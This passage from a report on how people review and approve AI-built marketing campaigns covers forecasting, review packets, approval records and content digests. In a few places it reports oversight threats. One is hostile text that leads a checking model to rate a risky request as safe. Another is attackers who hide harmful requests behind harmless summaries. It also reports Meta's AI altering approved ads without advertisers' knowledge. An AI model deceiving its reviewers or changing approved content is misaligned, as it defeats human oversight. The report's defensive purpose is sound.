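| Nudge units' trials | varied | 1.6 points | 5.0 points (behavioural scientists) |

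The forecasters in the CVS study knew the baseline vaccination rate but still overestimated the messages' effect. The researchers suggest that the forecasters didn't allow for how low the baseline was. Earlier reminders had raised vaccination rates by up to four percentage points in places where far more people were getting vaccinated anyway, and the experts' forecast of about three points would have been reasonable there. A past result is a better guide if it comes from a campaign with a similar baseline.

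Laypeople also ranked the messages much less accurately at CVS, where their forecasts had a correlation of −0.01 with the results, compared with 0.6 at Walmart. The experts' correlation at CVS was 0.24. The CVS messages had similar effects, though, with only 0.26 points between the best and the worst. After an adjustment for luck, the worst message produced about 80% of the best one's gain. An approver who picked the wrong variant would have lost much less than one who decided not to send a reminder.

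Experts can do better in some conditions. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes under 15 incentives. The experts' average forecast came quite close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. However, the experts had first seen how people performed under three rates of pay, and Bowen found that a straight line through those three results predicted the results for the other incentives about as well. These findings suggest that a marketing team should average several forecasts and start from past results in the same setting.

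### How often a new version wins

All 22 flu reminders and all eight booster reminders beat their control groups, while fewer than half of the gym programmes did. These control groups received no messages, whereas a marketing team more often wants to know whether a new email beats the one it already sends. A company should therefore expect lower success rates from most of its own tests.

Seven of the eight sets of texts in the CVS data added something to a plain reminder, such as local infection rates, a link to facts about boosters or the free ride. Only the set that suggested a specific time and place for the appointment, based on the patient's last vaccination, clearly beat the plain reminder after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Seven is a small sample, but all of these ideas came from a team that included nine behavioural science experts and knew the earlier research.

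New versions appear to win much more often in published collections of A/B tests. An A/B test randomly shows people one of two versions of a page or message and compares the results. In the collections that *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes, always predicting that the new version would win would be right about 75–85% of the time. Teams test versions they expect to win, and the people who compile the collections prefer to include wins.

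Forecasting software can look more accurate than it is if the new version of the message won most of the tests used to evaluate it. Suppose a vendor says that its AI picks the winner 80% of the time on published tests. If the new version won 80% of those tests, software that always chose the new version would do just as well without analyzing the messages. At a company whose new versions win a third of the time, that software would be right a third of the time. The vendor should therefore report how often the new version won in its test data. A company that records all its own tests, including the failures, can calculate how often its own new versions win.

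### Forecasts from language models

A language model can predict the results of a hundred variants in minutes, whereas testing each on 30,000 people would require three million participants. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarizes the best-known early study, by Hewitt and colleagues in 2024, which found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments. In many cases it did so more reliably than human experts.

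Some of the experiments in that study were unpublished, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 succeeded only by reproducing results from its training data. A recent model that picks the "waiting for you" texts as the best flu reminder may be reproducing the Walmart paper's result, and it could not do the same for a shop's new email. A company should therefore test any newer model on results that were unpublished when the model's training ended. Its own past campaigns are ideal for this if it has kept the results private.

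An approver needs to know how large a message's effect will be, as well as how it ranks against the alternatives. A model might predict gains of 1, 2 and 3 points for three emails whose real gains are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correct ranking would help the marketing team choose an email, but the inflated predictions could lead an approver to accept a discount that costs more than it earns.

Models can also predict effects that are too small. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper by three Spotify researchers, compared a model's responses with people's on a large archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy. The model's raw outputs recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people. This shortfall is more striking because the archive is public, so the model may have seen some of the results in training.

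The researchers closed the gap by calibration, using data on people's actual responses to learn how to convert the model's outputs into forecasts of those responses. A company can't get the same benefit by multiplying every AI forecast by 2.6, because the correction is valid only under two conditions. The model's output has to capture everything about the message that changes how people respond, and the relationship between outputs and responses has to be the same for the new audience as for the old one. If a picture makes an email successful and the model reads only the text, the first condition fails. If the company calibrates on regular customers and then writes to people who haven't ordered for 90 days, the second may fail.

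Persson and colleagues provide a test that can show the first condition is false, and a limit on the estimate's error when the old and new audiences only partly overlap. Both require data on how real people responded. Calibration can therefore reduce the number of experiments a company needs, but the company must have run at least one before it can calibrate.

Some systems go further and simulate individual customers. The user gives the model a persona, such as a retired teacher who buys garden tools in spring, asks how that person would respond to an email, and repeats this for thousands of personas. Even when the output looks convincingly like customer data, with the simulated population opening 20% of emails just as the real one does, the two populations could react quite differently to a new subject line. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026)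 makes the same point in its title. According to the 2025 summary of Hewitt's work, models predict some field experiments poorly, particularly those on sensitive subjects such as gender and ethnicity.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) proposes that the company still run its A/B test on real people and use simulated responses only to make the result more precise. The benefit depends on how closely the simulated responses match the real ones. With the usual statistical adjustment, a correlation of 0.3 between the two would reduce the number of people needed by at most about 9%, and a correlation of 0.6 by at most about 36%. If the simulation is poor, the company gains very little, but a large enough test still measures the real effect. An approver who relied on the simulation alone would have no data from real people to correct a wrong forecast.

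Another approach is to let the model make no prediction when its confidence is low. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* describes a system that does this when forecasting the winner of an A/B test. Its developers committed to their hypotheses and predictions in advance over a six-week programme, and most of the results were negative. One version of the system survived, but its test on fresh data was inconclusive, and a larger test is under way. To their credit, the developers published these results about a system they hope to sell. The results also suggest that approvers should be wary of vendors who report only successes.

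### What a forecast has to state

A forecast such as "this email will increase orders by 20%" is nearly useless without a baseline, because 20% could mean going from 20 orders to 24 or from 2,000 to 2,400. The approver needs to see the expected result with and without the campaign, and the difference between them as an absolute number.

The measured effect also depends on the period. The CVS reminders raised booster vaccinations by 21% over 30 days but by only 9% over 90 days. The gain in percentage points slipped only from 1.05 to 0.90, but the percentage increase fell by more than half because many more people in the control group had got a booster by then. Showing the approver the gain in percentage points would make it harder for someone to mislead them by quoting only the 21% to promote the texts or only the 9% to cut their budget.

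The forecast should also give a range that the true gain will probably fall within. This range is fairly wide even after a large test. With 30,000 people per reminder, as in the Walmart test, chance alone could easily make two equally good reminders differ by 0.7 points. With 5,000 people per reminder, they could differ by about 1.8 points, which is nearly as much as the average reminder's effect.

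The interval should be even wider when the evidence comes from a different campaign, so the approver also needs to know the forecast's source. Suppose a pharmacy wants to predict the effect of a reminder for a vaccine that 15% of its patients normally get. If the reminder adds as many percentage points as those at Walmart and CVS did, the gain will be between one and two points. If it produces the same percentage increase instead, the gain will be between one and three. Nobody knows which assumption is right for this pharmacy, so a fair forecast would be "one to three points, based on two other pharmacy chains". A forecast of "2.1 points" with no source would give the approver less information, even though it looks more precise.

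The approver should also see how accurate the same forecaster or software has been. If its last 20 forecasts averaged a gain of one point but the gain measured in holdout tests averaged 0.3, the approver can discount the next forecast. This comparison should use forecasts for campaigns the company launched, because choosing the highest forecast brings back the winner's curse. Suppose an AI system writes 100 variants that would each gain exactly 0.5 points, and its forecasts are typically off by half a point in either direction. The highest forecast will be about 1.75 points, more than three times the real gain, even though the forecasts are right on average. This exaggeration grows with the number of variants.

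## What the approver should see: a worked example

A forecast is only one part of the review packet. In many of the earlier cases, people approved or checked something without seeing the most important fact.

| Case | What people had in front of them | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| KFC Germany | Nothing, because the alert bypassed approval | The finished text |
| Google's cheese advertisement | Websites repeating the figure | The figure's original source |
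| Starbucks Korea | An email with the design attached | The design, if they left the attachment closed |
| Bee Cheng Hiang | Logs showing that the program was sending | The test email as a customer would see it |
| Cigna | Batches of refusals | The patients' files, which they didn't open |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | The agent's next step | The earlier steps that made it unsafe |
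| Anthropic's testers | The text of a dangerous command | Nothing essential |

Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could read, so the packet has to make the important facts hard to miss, not just include them.

In this fictional example, a lender wants to promote balance transfers, which let people move debt from another company's credit card to one of the lender's. It charges no interest on the moved debt for 18 months, but takes a 3% fee on the amount moved. An AI system has sorted 120,000 of the lender's customers into six segments. It has written four messages for each segment and ten variants of each message, which makes 6 × 4 × 10 = 240 versions. Each customer would get one version by email.

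### The original instruction

The packet opens with the marketing director's instruction, word for word: "Offer the 18-month balance transfer to our card customers, one email each. Leave out anyone in payment difficulty. Close the offer on 30 November." Next to each part of the instruction, the approver sees what the system built.

| Instruction | What the system built | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
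| "one email each" | One email per customer | Matches |
| "Leave out anyone in payment difficulty" | Leaves out customers with an overdue payment | **Departs:** includes 1,500 customers on repayment plans |
| "Close the offer on 30 November" | Closes on 7 December, after another payday | **Departs:** one week longer |

A repayment plan lets someone who can't afford the normal payments pay less for a while. As long as they keep to the plan, the lender's database shows nothing overdue, so the system's rule doesn't exclude them.

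The exact words matter because if the packet showed only the system's paraphrase, "exclude overdue accounts", the segment rules would match it and the approver would see no problem.

A departure can also be an improvement. The later closing date may well bring in more transfers, but the director should decide whether to use it, since she may have had a reason for choosing November.

The check for departures can't rely only on the system that wrote the rule, because that system has already treated "overdue" and "in payment difficulty" as the same thing. In this example, the lender finds the 1,500 customers by comparing the segments with a list kept by the team that arranges repayment plans.

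### Who is in the segments

The packet then shows how the system arrived at 120,000 people. The lender has 171,000 card customers. The system removed 38,000 who had not agreed to marketing emails, 9,000 with an overdue payment and 4,000 with an open complaint. An approver should question any exclusion that removed nobody. If the consent line read "0 removed", the rule would most likely be broken, since some of 171,000 customers will surely have unsubscribed. Seeing such a line would have helped Sky Betting's approver.

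The remaining customers fall into six segments. Anyone who fits more than one rule goes into the first that applies.

| Segment rule | Customers | On a repayment plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes more than 80% of their credit limit | 12,000 | 1,140 | 9.5% |
| Has transferred a balance before | 22,000 | 60 | 0.3% |
| Opened a card in the past year | 18,000 | 90 | 0.5% |
| Owes a smaller balance | 34,000 | 210 | 0.6% |
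| Pays in full every month | 26,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Has not used the card for six months | 8,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 120,000 | 1,500 | 1.25% |

An approver who saw only a headcount of 120,000 would not know about the 1,500 customers on repayment plans, and even the overall share of 1.25% might look tolerable. The breakdown shows that almost one in ten customers near their credit limit is on a repayment plan. The system may have named this segment "High-potential savers", so the packet should give the rule that defines the segment instead of its name.

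Some of the other 10,860 customers may also be in financial trouble but not have told the lender, since people in trouble often owe close to their limit. Removing the 1,140 wouldn't settle this, so the approver might reasonably leave out the whole segment or send it to someone who knows more about lending.

A segment can also depend on sensitive information that doesn't appear in its rule. When an agent makes a new file from several others, monitoring software built by Hossain and colleagues marks the new file as derived from all of them, even if the agent copied only part of each. A lender could mark segments the same way, so that one built from a "spending score" would carry a health-data label if the score used pharmacy purchases. This would produce some unnecessary warnings, but it might have revealed what Easylife was inferring from purchases of jar openers.

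### Reading 240 versions

At 30 seconds each, the 240 versions take two hours to read. Suppose two contain errors. One promises 24 months without interest instead of 18, and the other says there is no fee. An approver with half an hour might read a random sample of 60 and approve the rest if those look fine.

The sample leaves 180 versions unread. The chance that the first defective version is among them is 180/240. If it is, 179 of the other 239 versions are also unread, so the chance that the second defective version is among those is 179/239. The chance of missing both is therefore:

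(180/240) × (179/239) ≈ 0.56

The approver would miss both errors 56% of the time, even if they recognised every error they read. If they noticed only half of the errors they read, they would miss both about 77% of the time. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one error, they would have to read 186 versions, which would save only 27 minutes compared with reading everything.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten of the 240 versions were defective, a sample of 60 would miss all ten about 5% of the time. Sampling works much better for common faults. If a tenth of the versions had a broken greeting, the sample would almost certainly include one.

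The lender can do better by having software list each different wording of a claim and the number of versions that use it. The approver would see "0% for 18 months" in 239 versions and "0% for 24 months" in one. If the list put the rarest wordings first, both errors would appear near the top. An error in every version, such as a wrong closing date, would appear on only one line. If the 240 versions contained 35 different wordings, the approver could read the list in about 12 minutes at 20 seconds per wording.

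This depends on how the software decides that two wordings make the same claim. "No interest for 18 months" and "nothing to pay for 18 months" look similar, but the second is false because customers still have to make monthly payments. If the software grouped them, the approver would never see the false one. The software should therefore combine only wordings that are identical apart from punctuation and capital letters, even if that makes the list longer.

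Automatic checks can compare every rate, fee and date with the official terms of the offer, and hold any version that mentions 0% without the fee. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends fixed rules for deciding which actions need human review, with an AI model's opinion as an optional extra. AWS's concern is hostile text that causes the model to rate a risky request as safe. For a lender, the more ordinary danger is that a model that writes "nothing to pay" will also accept the phrase when checking. The lender could avoid many of these errors by inserting the rate, period and fee from a locked record instead of having the AI write them. The emails would be a little more repetitive, which seems a minor drawback.

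Several true statements can together create a problem that neither the list nor the checks would reveal. An email might include "Running out of room on your card?" and "a fresh start", then end with "Apply in two minutes". Each phrase might pass alone, but together they encourage someone with too much debt to borrow in a hurry. The approver should therefore read all 40 versions written for customers near their credit limit, which takes 20 minutes.

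The approver could then spend ten minutes checking 20 of the other 200 versions, chosen at random. Any error in this sample would mean the automatic checks had missed something, though a sample this small wouldn't show that all 200 are sound. The whole review would take about 42 minutes instead of two hours.

### The expected impact

The lender sets aside 12,000 customers at random as a holdout and plans to email the other 108,000. It expects 2.0% of them to apply for a transfer without any email, which makes 2,160 applications. The forecast gain is 0.4 percentage points, with a likely range of −0.1 to 0.9. Applied to 108,000 people, this gives:

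108,000 × 0.004 = 432 extra applications, with a range of −108 to 972

The packet should show all of these numbers, not just the total of 2,592 expected applications. The range includes a loss because an email about balance transfers could prompt some customers to compare lenders and choose a competitor.

Showing the campaign's break-even gain would also help. If the campaign costs as much as the lender earns from 200 transfers, and every application leads to a transfer, the break-even gain is about 0.19 points. The forecast is comfortably above that, but much of its range is below. The approver should also see the forecast's source and how accurate earlier forecasts were.

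The holdout will later provide a more precise estimate of the gain. If the true gain is 0.4 points, the measured gain will usually fall between about 0.13 and 0.67 points, a range roughly half as wide as the forecast's.

The lender would also lose few applications by leaving out the 1,500 customers on repayment plans. The random holdout would include about 150 of them, so about 1,350 would get the email. At the average gain, they would bring in five extra applications, or 16 if the email worked three times as well on them. The forecast counts each of those applications as a success, although some would come from people the lender had meant to protect.

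### Who could be harmed

For each serious risk, the approver needs to know who could be harmed, how many people, whether the lender can undo the harm, and who can stop it.

| Who could be harmed | How many | Can the lender undo it? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on repayment plans, who may take on more debt | About 1,350 | It can't recall the email, but can decline applications and refund fees | Email manager, until sending ends |
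| Customers who rely on a wrong fee or period | About 450 per wrong version | Mostly, by honouring the mistaken offer | Email manager, until sending ends |
| People who seldom see the offer if the lender also advertises on social media | Unknown before launch | It can change the advertising, but people may already have paid interest elsewhere | Advertising manager |

The first risk is easy to underestimate because the offer sounds helpful. A transfer clears the debt on another company's card, and the customer can then use that card to borrow again. After 18 months they may owe money on both cards.

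"Who can stop it" should give a name and a phone number, because a department may not answer at seven in the evening. The lender can also send the 108,000 emails in stages, because nobody can prevent much harm once they have all gone out at once. If it sends 18,000 an hour for six hours, someone who notices a mistake after the first batch can still keep it from 90,000 people.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists flagging irreversible actions as a way for people to oversee AI agents. It also mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers hiding harmful requests behind harmless-looking summaries, to exploit people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them. The counts in the risk table should therefore come directly from the lender's database, not from a summary by the AI that built the campaign.

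### The people chosen and the people reached

An email reaches every address on the list except the few that bounce. But if the lender advertises the same offer on Facebook, it chooses only who may see the advertisement, and software run by Meta, Facebook's owner, determines which of those people do.

Meta holds an auction whenever it has space to show someone an advertisement. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

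total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of the chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose the lender's bid is 1, its quality score is 0.01 and the best rival has a total value of 0.025. If Meta's software gives a customer a 2% chance of clicking, the lender's total is 0.03 and it wins. For a customer with a 1% chance, the total is 0.02 and it loses. If the software gives men higher estimates than women, men will see the offer more often, even if the lender's audience is evenly split.

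*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports that Facebook showed real job and housing advertisements unevenly by gender and race even though the advertisers' targeting was neutral, and that the advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content both contributed. The lender's ten variants could therefore reach different kinds of people just because their pictures differ.

Competition between advertisers can have the same effect. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, cite a study in which advertisements for science and technology jobs went mostly to men because women were more expensive to reach. They also examined Google advertisements that a state agency ran for small business owners in 2024. The agency wanted half of its audience to be women, but Google showed the advertisements more often to people it had labelled male.

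Corpus and Koenecke reduced that skew by splitting the budget between separate campaigns, including one that could reach people Google had not labelled as male or female. An American lender probably can't copy this, because advertising platforms don't let advertisers in the United States target credit offers by demographic group.

In 2022 the US government accused Meta of discriminating in housing advertising, partly through the algorithms that decide who sees each advertisement. Meta settled and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It also built a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids so that the people who see a housing advertisement more closely resemble those eligible to see it. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the agreement (U.S. Department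 of Justice, 2022).

The settlement measures the gap by comparing each group's share of views. If men and women should each receive 50% of the views but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0% of them. One weakness is that the measure counts views instead of people. As Imana and colleagues point out, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

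The same researchers tested the system by running identical advertisements with and without it. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across all 36 comparisons, the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and each person cost 12.0% more to reach.

The result for credit is less encouraging. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to credit advertisements, so the researchers declared a hair product advertisement as a credit advertisement and ran it to three audiences. The variance stayed above 10% each time, about as high as without the system. The test was small, the advertisement had nothing to do with loans, and Meta may have changed the system since. Even so, the lender shouldn't assume that Meta will correct a skew in who sees the lender's offer.

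The legal pressure may also have eased. The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). Unless it was extended, it no longer requires Meta to meet the housing targets. Those targets never covered credit.

A month before that date, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026) still barred American advertisers of financial products from choosing their audience's gender and, generally, from narrowing its age range. It also barred them from using "lookalike" audiences, which resemble existing customers. These rules limit whom the lender can choose, but don't ensure that Meta's software shows the advertisement evenly to everyone eligible.

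A court may decide how far a platform is responsible for this. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, is suing Meta in Washington, D.C., for allegedly steering for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users. On 24 July 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the case as one of the few focused solely on how a platform delivers advertisements.

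Before launch, no review packet can show who will see an advertisement, so the lender's approver could authorise a one-day trial with a small budget and compare the people reached with the audience targeted. If women made up half of the targeted audience but only 40% of the views, the advertising manager could pause the advertisement and try another picture. This comparison would miss racial disparities, because Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement.

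### The approver's choices

Just above the buttons, the packet gives the most serious consequence in one sentence: "About 1,350 of the 108,000 people who will receive this offer are on repayment plans." The screen designed by Hossain and colleagues has its statement in the same place. Both statements describe the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the instruction and decide whether it is one.

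The approver can then approve the campaign, approve it in part, return it or reject it. Approving launches exactly what the packet shows.

Partial approval suits a campaign with a few faults that can be removed without affecting the rest. The approver could remove the 1,500 customers on repayment plans and the two defective versions, and approve everything else. The software would reassign customers who were due to receive those versions to another approved one, then show the new totals of 106,650 contacted and 11,850 held out before the approver confirms. Under this option, the approver should be able to remove things but not rewrite them, to avoid the unchecked edits that MoEngage allows.

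The approver should return the campaign if somebody has to make a change or answer a question, such as whether the director accepts the later closing date. The approver should reject a campaign that shouldn't run in any form, for instance if the lender has decided to stop encouraging people to transfer debt. Rejection needs its own button, which Journey Optimizer lacks. If the approver doesn't answer in time, the campaign should stay on hold and go to a named deputy. AWS similarly recommends blocking an action if no reviewer responds.

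*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a broader move away from simple approve-or-reject decisions. One AWS product, for example, lets a person change the details of an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. These examples show that companies find the extra choices useful, but not that approvers make better decisions with them.

The parts of the lender's packet have very different amounts of support.

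| Part of the packet | Basis |
|---|---|
| Original instruction, exact action, combined consequence and links to evidence | Evidence from a study of 80 volunteers, which tested the four together |
| Baseline, absolute gain and range | Evidence that forecasts are often too high; judgement that this display corrects for it |
| People chosen compared with people reached | Evidence that delivery can be skewed; judgement that a one-day trial will reveal it |
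| Chance that a sample misses an error | Arithmetic |
| Counts of exclusions and vulnerable customers | Judgement, based on cases such as Sky Betting |
| List of claims and full reading of high-risk versions | Judgement |
| Risk table and four choices | Judgement, with similar advice from AWS |

A fuller packet also takes more effort to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the consequence screen scored 81.7% for comprehension, compared with 57.1% for those with the short description. But they also rated the work as much more demanding (43.0 compared with 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire). The lender could reduce the effort by moving some details behind links, but approvers may never open them, as happened with the Starbucks attachment. The instruction, the departures from it and the 1,350 people should therefore go on the first screen, and the list of 35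 wordings can go on the next.

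## How the approval is recorded and tested

After the lender's approver decides, the lender needs to store an approval record that shows who approved what, when, on what information and within what limits. The launch system uses this record to determine whether to send the emails, and an investigator may need it a year later to find out how a mistake got through.

### What existing records leave out

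The rules in the earlier cases require parts of such a record. An American broker must keep the advertisement, the principal's name and the date. A British drug company must also keep the certificate and a list of recipients. Signatories to the EU's code on AI-generated content must document their review policy but not each review. None of these rules requires a copy of everything the approver relied on, such as the segment rules or a forecast.

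Marketing software keeps similar details. Insider One's log shows who received the request, who approved or rejected it, and when, according to the vendor's *FAQ about Campaign Approval Mechanism*. Companies can't export the log, so they may lose it if they change software. Oracle's *Requesting and Granting Email Campaign Approval* tells approvers to provide details when they reject a campaign, but doesn't mention reasons for approving one. A company is more likely to need the reasons for an approval, since only approved campaigns reach customers.

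Braze's *Approving campaigns* describes a feature, off by default, with separate approvals for the messages, the delivery, the target audience and the customer actions that count as success. An investigator could at least see from such a record that somebody had approved the audience.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, are a better model. The official online text, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record by ordinary means. The system must also log every change automatically, without hiding earlier information. These rules cover records the agency requires, so they don't bind a lender,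 but a lender can adopt them.

In Journey Optimizer, a lawyer has to launch a whole campaign to approve one claim. Under a system like Part 11, where signers state what their signature means, the lawyer could sign for "review of the fee wording" and leave the launch to someone else.

Part 11's requirements are much better for proving who signed than for showing how carefully the signer read. For example, a Cigna doctor who refused 50 claims in ten seconds could have met all of the requirements.

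### A record for the lender's campaign

Suppose the lender's approver returned the campaign once because of the closing date, then approved part of the corrected version. The names and figures in this sample record are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver and role | Helen Marsh, consumer lending manager; took no part in building the campaign |
| Time | Opened the packet on 3 November 2026 at 10:02; decided at 10:51 |
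| Meaning of signature | Approves the content and audience, and authorises the launch |
| Decision | Approved in part |
| Earlier decision | Returned on 2 November; closing date moved back from 7 to 30 November |
| Reasons | Removed 1,500 customers on repayment plans because the director's instruction excludes anyone in payment difficulty. Removed version 87 (promises 24 months) and version 203 (says there is no fee). |
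| Conditions | No more than 18,000 emails an hour; email manager on duty until sending ends |
| Packet shown | Third packet, stored exactly as displayed |
| Content | 238 emails and the linked terms page, each with its digest |
| Segment rules | Six segment rules and four exclusions, with their digest; 106,650 people to contact and 11,850 held out |
| Permitted change in audience | Total may move by up to 1%; nobody on a repayment plan |
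| Model and prompts | Exact model version, settings and stored prompts |
| Spending limit | £9,000; no paid advertising |
| Expiry | 5 November at 18:00, or on any change that needs fresh approval |

Software can fill in most of the approval record, so the approver only has to write a few sentences. The reasons for approval should mention something specific to the campaign, because an approver could write "looks good" without reading it.

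The lender should store the packet itself instead of a link to a live dashboard, whose numbers will have changed by the time anyone investigates. If the packet had left out the customers on repayment plans, the stored copy would show that Marsh couldn't have known about them.

The lender can use the model and prompt versions to find other campaigns that came from a faulty prompt. An investigator probably won't be able to recreate the same emails from them, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

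### Tying the approval to one version

A cryptographic digest is a short code that software computes from the exact contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file produces a different digest, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

When Marsh approves the campaign, the lender's system computes a digest for every item she approved. It then lists the items' names and digests in a fixed order and computes a digest of the whole list:

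D = H(name₁, H(item₁), name₂, H(item₂), …, nameₙ, H(itemₙ))

Here H is SHA-256, and D is stored in the approval record. Just before sending the material, the launch system recomputes D from it. If a colleague has changed "18 months" to "24 months" in one email, the new D won't match and the system sends nothing. The list then shows which email changed.

The launch system has to calculate the digest itself. If it accepts a digest from the AI system that built the campaign, a match only shows that the AI system supplied the same 64 characters twice. The launch system also has to send the same copy it checked, or someone could change the email between the check and the sending.

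One existing example is GitHub, a site where programmers store and review software. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site records the set of changes that a reviewer approved. A project can have GitHub dismiss the approval if that set later changes, and nobody can then add the work to the protected part of the project until someone approves it again.

GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes fixes for two gaps. An approval can now go stale when the underlying version of the project changes, even if the proposed changes stay the same. An approval also counts only for the request the reviewer approved, whereas GitHub previously could combine approvals from separate requests for the same work. A marketing team would make a similar mistake if it counted the lawyer's approval of one campaign and the manager's approval of another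 as two approvals of the same email.

GitHub also offers a less strict option that keeps older approvals if someone other than the author of the latest change approves that change. This saves time on large jobs, but GitHub says dismissing older approvals is safer when there is concern that people might add unapproved content. By default, neither protection applies to administrators, so a lender should make sure that its head of marketing can't switch off the launch check when a campaign is running late.

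The digest detects changes only to the items on the list. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined the history of 20 public software projects, each with a main file that someone might approve and other files that it draws on. Of 542 updates that changed any of these files, 296 (55%) left the main file untouched, so a digest of that file alone would have missed them. One project accounted for 130 of the 296, but without it the share was still 44%.

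An email has the same weakness if it pulls in a shared banner, a price from a product database or a linked page of terms. The email's own digest can stay the same while the customer sees a different offer. The lender should include these items in D, or insert their contents into the email before approval.

AI agents are not yet reliable at listing the files that an approval should cover. Hossen asked two coding agents to do this, and 59 of 62 attempts covered all the necessary files in the workspace. Two of the failed attempts calculated their digests correctly but left out every configuration file that determined what would be built. It would be safer for the launch system to list what it loads and treat the agent's list as a suggestion.

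An approval that covers more items has to be renewed more often. In Hossen's projects, about one update in ten would have required renewing an approval that covered all the relevant files. That rate seems reasonable for a credit offer, particularly if the approver sees only what changed.

### Audiences and advertisements that keep changing

A fixed list of recipients would soon be out of date. Adobe's *Audience evaluation methods* explains that Journey Optimizer re-evaluates some segments every 24 hours, so people can enter or leave a segment between approval and launch. If each such change cancelled the approval, the lender could almost never launch a campaign. Freezing the list would be worse, because the lender would email people who had since unsubscribed.

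The lender can tie the approval to the segment rules and limit how much the resulting list may change. Before each hourly batch, the launch system would run the exclusions again and remove anyone who had unsubscribed or started a repayment plan. It would hold the campaign if the list's total changed by more than 1%. The system should also keep the original holdout group, since someone left out on Wednesday could otherwise get the email on Thursday and spoil the comparison.

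The limit on numbers also catches changes that the digest can't. Suppose the database team redefines "overdue" from one day late to 30 days late. The wording of the rule, "exclude overdue accounts", stays the same, so its digest still matches, but the rule now excludes perhaps 3,000 people instead of 9,000. The other 6,000 would raise the total by about 5%, which exceeds the limit and stops the launch.

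An approval can also become invalid because conditions change after it is given. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) simulated five automated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were correct when given were no longer valid eight steps later. The paper proposes a "freshness contract" that requires an approval to be correct when given and still valid when used.

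The software estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the remaining safety margin by the rate at which that margin has recently shrunk. Suppose a shop has 900 discounted jumpers, expects its email to sell 600, and sells 50 a day to other customers. The margin is 300 jumpers, so the approval should last no more than 300 ÷ 50 = 6 days.

In the simulations, this method reduced the share of lapsed approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of that reduction may come from blocking actions that would have been fine. The estimate also fails when something changes suddenly, such as one customer buying 400 jumpers, so the shop should check its stock again at launch.

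Changes made on someone else's platform are harder to control. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), the clothing brand Snag Tights says Meta's AI tools altered its ads without its knowledge. An advertising agency says AI features came back on even when it duplicated approved ads. Glossy's *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* reports that altered versions made models thinner and replaced Black models with white women.

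Any of these changes should require new approval. It is unclear how common they are. An executive at another agency told Glossy that she hadn't seen other cases of AI-generated ads running without the advertiser's consent. Meta told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out at any time and are "always in control".

A digest check at upload can't detect changes the platform makes afterwards. Someone looking at the live advertisement may not see them either, because Meta says it runs its AI tests on a small share of views. The advertiser can include the platform's AI settings in the approval record and have software check them every hour and pause the campaign if one changes. If the platform doesn't report every version it shows, the advertiser still can't verify that people see only what the approver accepted.

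Insider One has a sensible rule for AI agents that a company runs itself. Nobody can edit a live campaign directly, so any change needs a new version and a new approval. The company can pause the old version or keep it running until the new one is approved. It should pause a version that contains a false claim, but can leave one running if the only proposed change is a new picture.

### Approving messages or approving limits

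If an agent changes its messages all day, approving every version may be impractical. The alternative is approval by limits, in which the approver sets limits on what the agent may do and the agent launches anything within them.

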